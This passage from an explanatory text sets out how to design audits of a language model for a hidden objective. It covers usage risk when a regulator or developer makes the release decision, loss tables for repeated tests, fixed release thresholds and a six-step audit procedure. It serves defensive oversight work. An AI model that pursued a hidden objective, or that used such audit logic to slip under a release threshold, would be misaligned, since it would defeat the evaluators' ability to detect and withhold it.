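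### When somebody else makes the decision

So far, the auditor's losses have determined the action. An outside auditor usually reports to a developer or a regulator, who may read the same evidence differently. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, judge an experiment by its usage risk, the experimenter's expected loss when the other party's rule picks the action:

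R(x) = E[L(a(y), s)]

Here a(y) is what the other party does after result y, and L is still the experimenter's loss. The usage risk equals the expected loss of the experimenter's own best action plus an "incompatibility cost", the extra loss from the other party's rule.

The table applies this to the base example, without D. The auditor would release the model if the probability of a hidden objective were below 4.8%. A strict regulator would require less than 1%, and a careless developer would accept anything under 8%.

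| Tests | Auditor decides (4.8%) | Regulator decides (1%) | Developer decides (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Strict test | 4.50 | 4.50 | 5.05 |
| B once | 2.45 | 4.50 | 2.45 |
| B twice, independent errors | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

A single run of B is useless to the regulator, because a negative result leaves the probability at 2.4%, so the auditor should run B twice or not at all. With the careless developer, the strict test leads to a higher expected loss than no test, even though it is accurate and the auditor reports it honestly. A negative result lowers the probability to 5.3%, and the developer releases a model that the auditor would withhold.

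Iqbal and Rainforth prove when more informative data can increase the expected loss, for rules that depend only on the experimenter's posterior. They plot the expected loss under the rule against the probability of each state. If the curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points, more informative data never increases the expected loss. If it does dip, there is some pair of experiments where the more informative one leads to a higher loss. The careless developer's curve drops from 8.0 to 4.6 at 8%, so it is not concave. No measure of information gain can rank the experiments correctly in such cases, because every such measure ranks the more informative one higher.

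They tested the approach in four simulated settings. In the one closest to an audit, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods for a sceptical buyer. The buyer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. A design policy that accounted for the buyer's rule made 96% of its first five inspections in those four zones. A second policy, which planned for the manufacturer's own decision, made 15% there and stopped once that decision was settled. Under the second policy, the buyer accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The average loss was 0.265 for the first policy, 0.648 for the second, and 0.524 for random inspection. When the researchers made the second policy use its full inspection budget, its loss fell to 0.414, so stopping too early caused much of the failure.

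The other three settings indicate when the best design changes:

- In a two-stage drug trial, planning for the wrong one of two similar approval tests cost less than 1% of the expected benefit. Planning for a regulator who shared the company's beliefs led to no trial at all, and so to no approval under either test.
- In an image task, a fixed classifier had to identify handwritten digits from partial measurements. Measurements chosen for that classifier gave the highest accuracy, especially when few were available. Measurements chosen for general information worked very well with a classifier trained alongside them but less well with the fixed one.
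- In a search for the best of 16 candidates, the decision-maker acted only on strong evidence. The ordinary and adapted designs were the same when the decision-maker had no extra caution, and the gap in results widened as caution increased.

The loss from ignoring the other party's rule is at most the incompatibility cost of the design that ignores it. If that cost is the same for every design, the best design does not change. An auditor can therefore plan for his own decision when the recipient would nearly always agree with him. Otherwise he needs to know the recipient's rule, or at least a set of plausible rules, so that he can average over them or guard against the worst one. Iqbal and Rainforth caution that the design is only as good as this description of the recipient.

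An auditor might also choose tests that push the recipient towards the auditor's preferred answer. A recipient who sees every result, understands the tests' error rates and chooses the best action by their own beliefs and losses should expect to do at least as well as with no data. This protection disappears if the auditor leaves out results, so an audit report should list every test the auditor ran.

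### A threshold fixed in advance

A developer or regulator can help the auditor by announcing the release threshold before testing starts. The auditor then knows that one run of B will not satisfy a 1% threshold, and neither side can move the threshold after seeing an inconvenient result. In the drug trial, the regulator could fix the test in advance because that test limits false approvals no matter how the company adjusts the trial halfway through.

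But readers can't tell from a threshold alone which losses it was based on. A threshold of 4.8% is right if releasing a model with a hidden objective is 20 times as bad as withholding a clean one, and a threshold of 1% implies a ratio of 99. If the model later gets access to customers' bank accounts, the ratio changes, but people may keep using the old threshold. If the result is reported only as a "pass", readers also can't tell whether the probability of a hidden objective was 4.7% or 0.1%.

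The threshold also doesn't cover dangers outside its definition, such as D. Applying it to the total probability of danger, including a catch-all, would account for them, but the regulator might then be unable to meet it. With a catch-all of 1%, repeating B cannot bring the total below 1.1%, so a 1% threshold would require a different kind of test.

### A combined procedure

An auditor could combine these ideas in six steps. No published audit of a language model appears to have tested them together.

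1. State the decision, the possible actions and the losses, and work out the release threshold. If somebody else will decide, ask for their threshold too.
2. List the hypotheses about the model with their probabilities, including a catch-all for dangers nobody has described. Set the reserve for open-ended work now, before any results come in.
3. For each test, write down how likely each result is under each listed hypothesis. The auditor needs these figures to value the tests, and later to recognise a surprise.
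4. Run the cheap tests first. Google DeepMind's team suggests starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something more complex only if these fail. Value the remaining tests in batches as well as singly, since several weak tests can be worth running when one is not.
5. Stop the targeted tests when the total probability of danger is below the threshold, or when even perfect information about the listed dangers would be worth less than the next test costs.
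6. Spend the reserve before making a recommendation, starting with results that no hypothesis predicted. If they point to a new danger, add it to the list and return to step 3. If there are no such results, spend the reserve on a broad search, such as reading transcripts chosen at random.

The order in step 6 matters because Bayes' rule can lower the probability of a hidden objective even when the result is very strange. Suppose the auditor runs 20 variations of B with independent errors, and 8 raise an alarm. A clean model would produce 8 or more alarms about once in 2,400 audits, and a model with a hidden objective would produce 8 or fewer about once in 10,000. Neither hypothesis fits well, but "clean" fits slightly better, so the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to 2.6%. An auditor who looked only at the threshold would recommend release. Under step 6, he would first use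 the reserve to find out what the eight alarms have in common.
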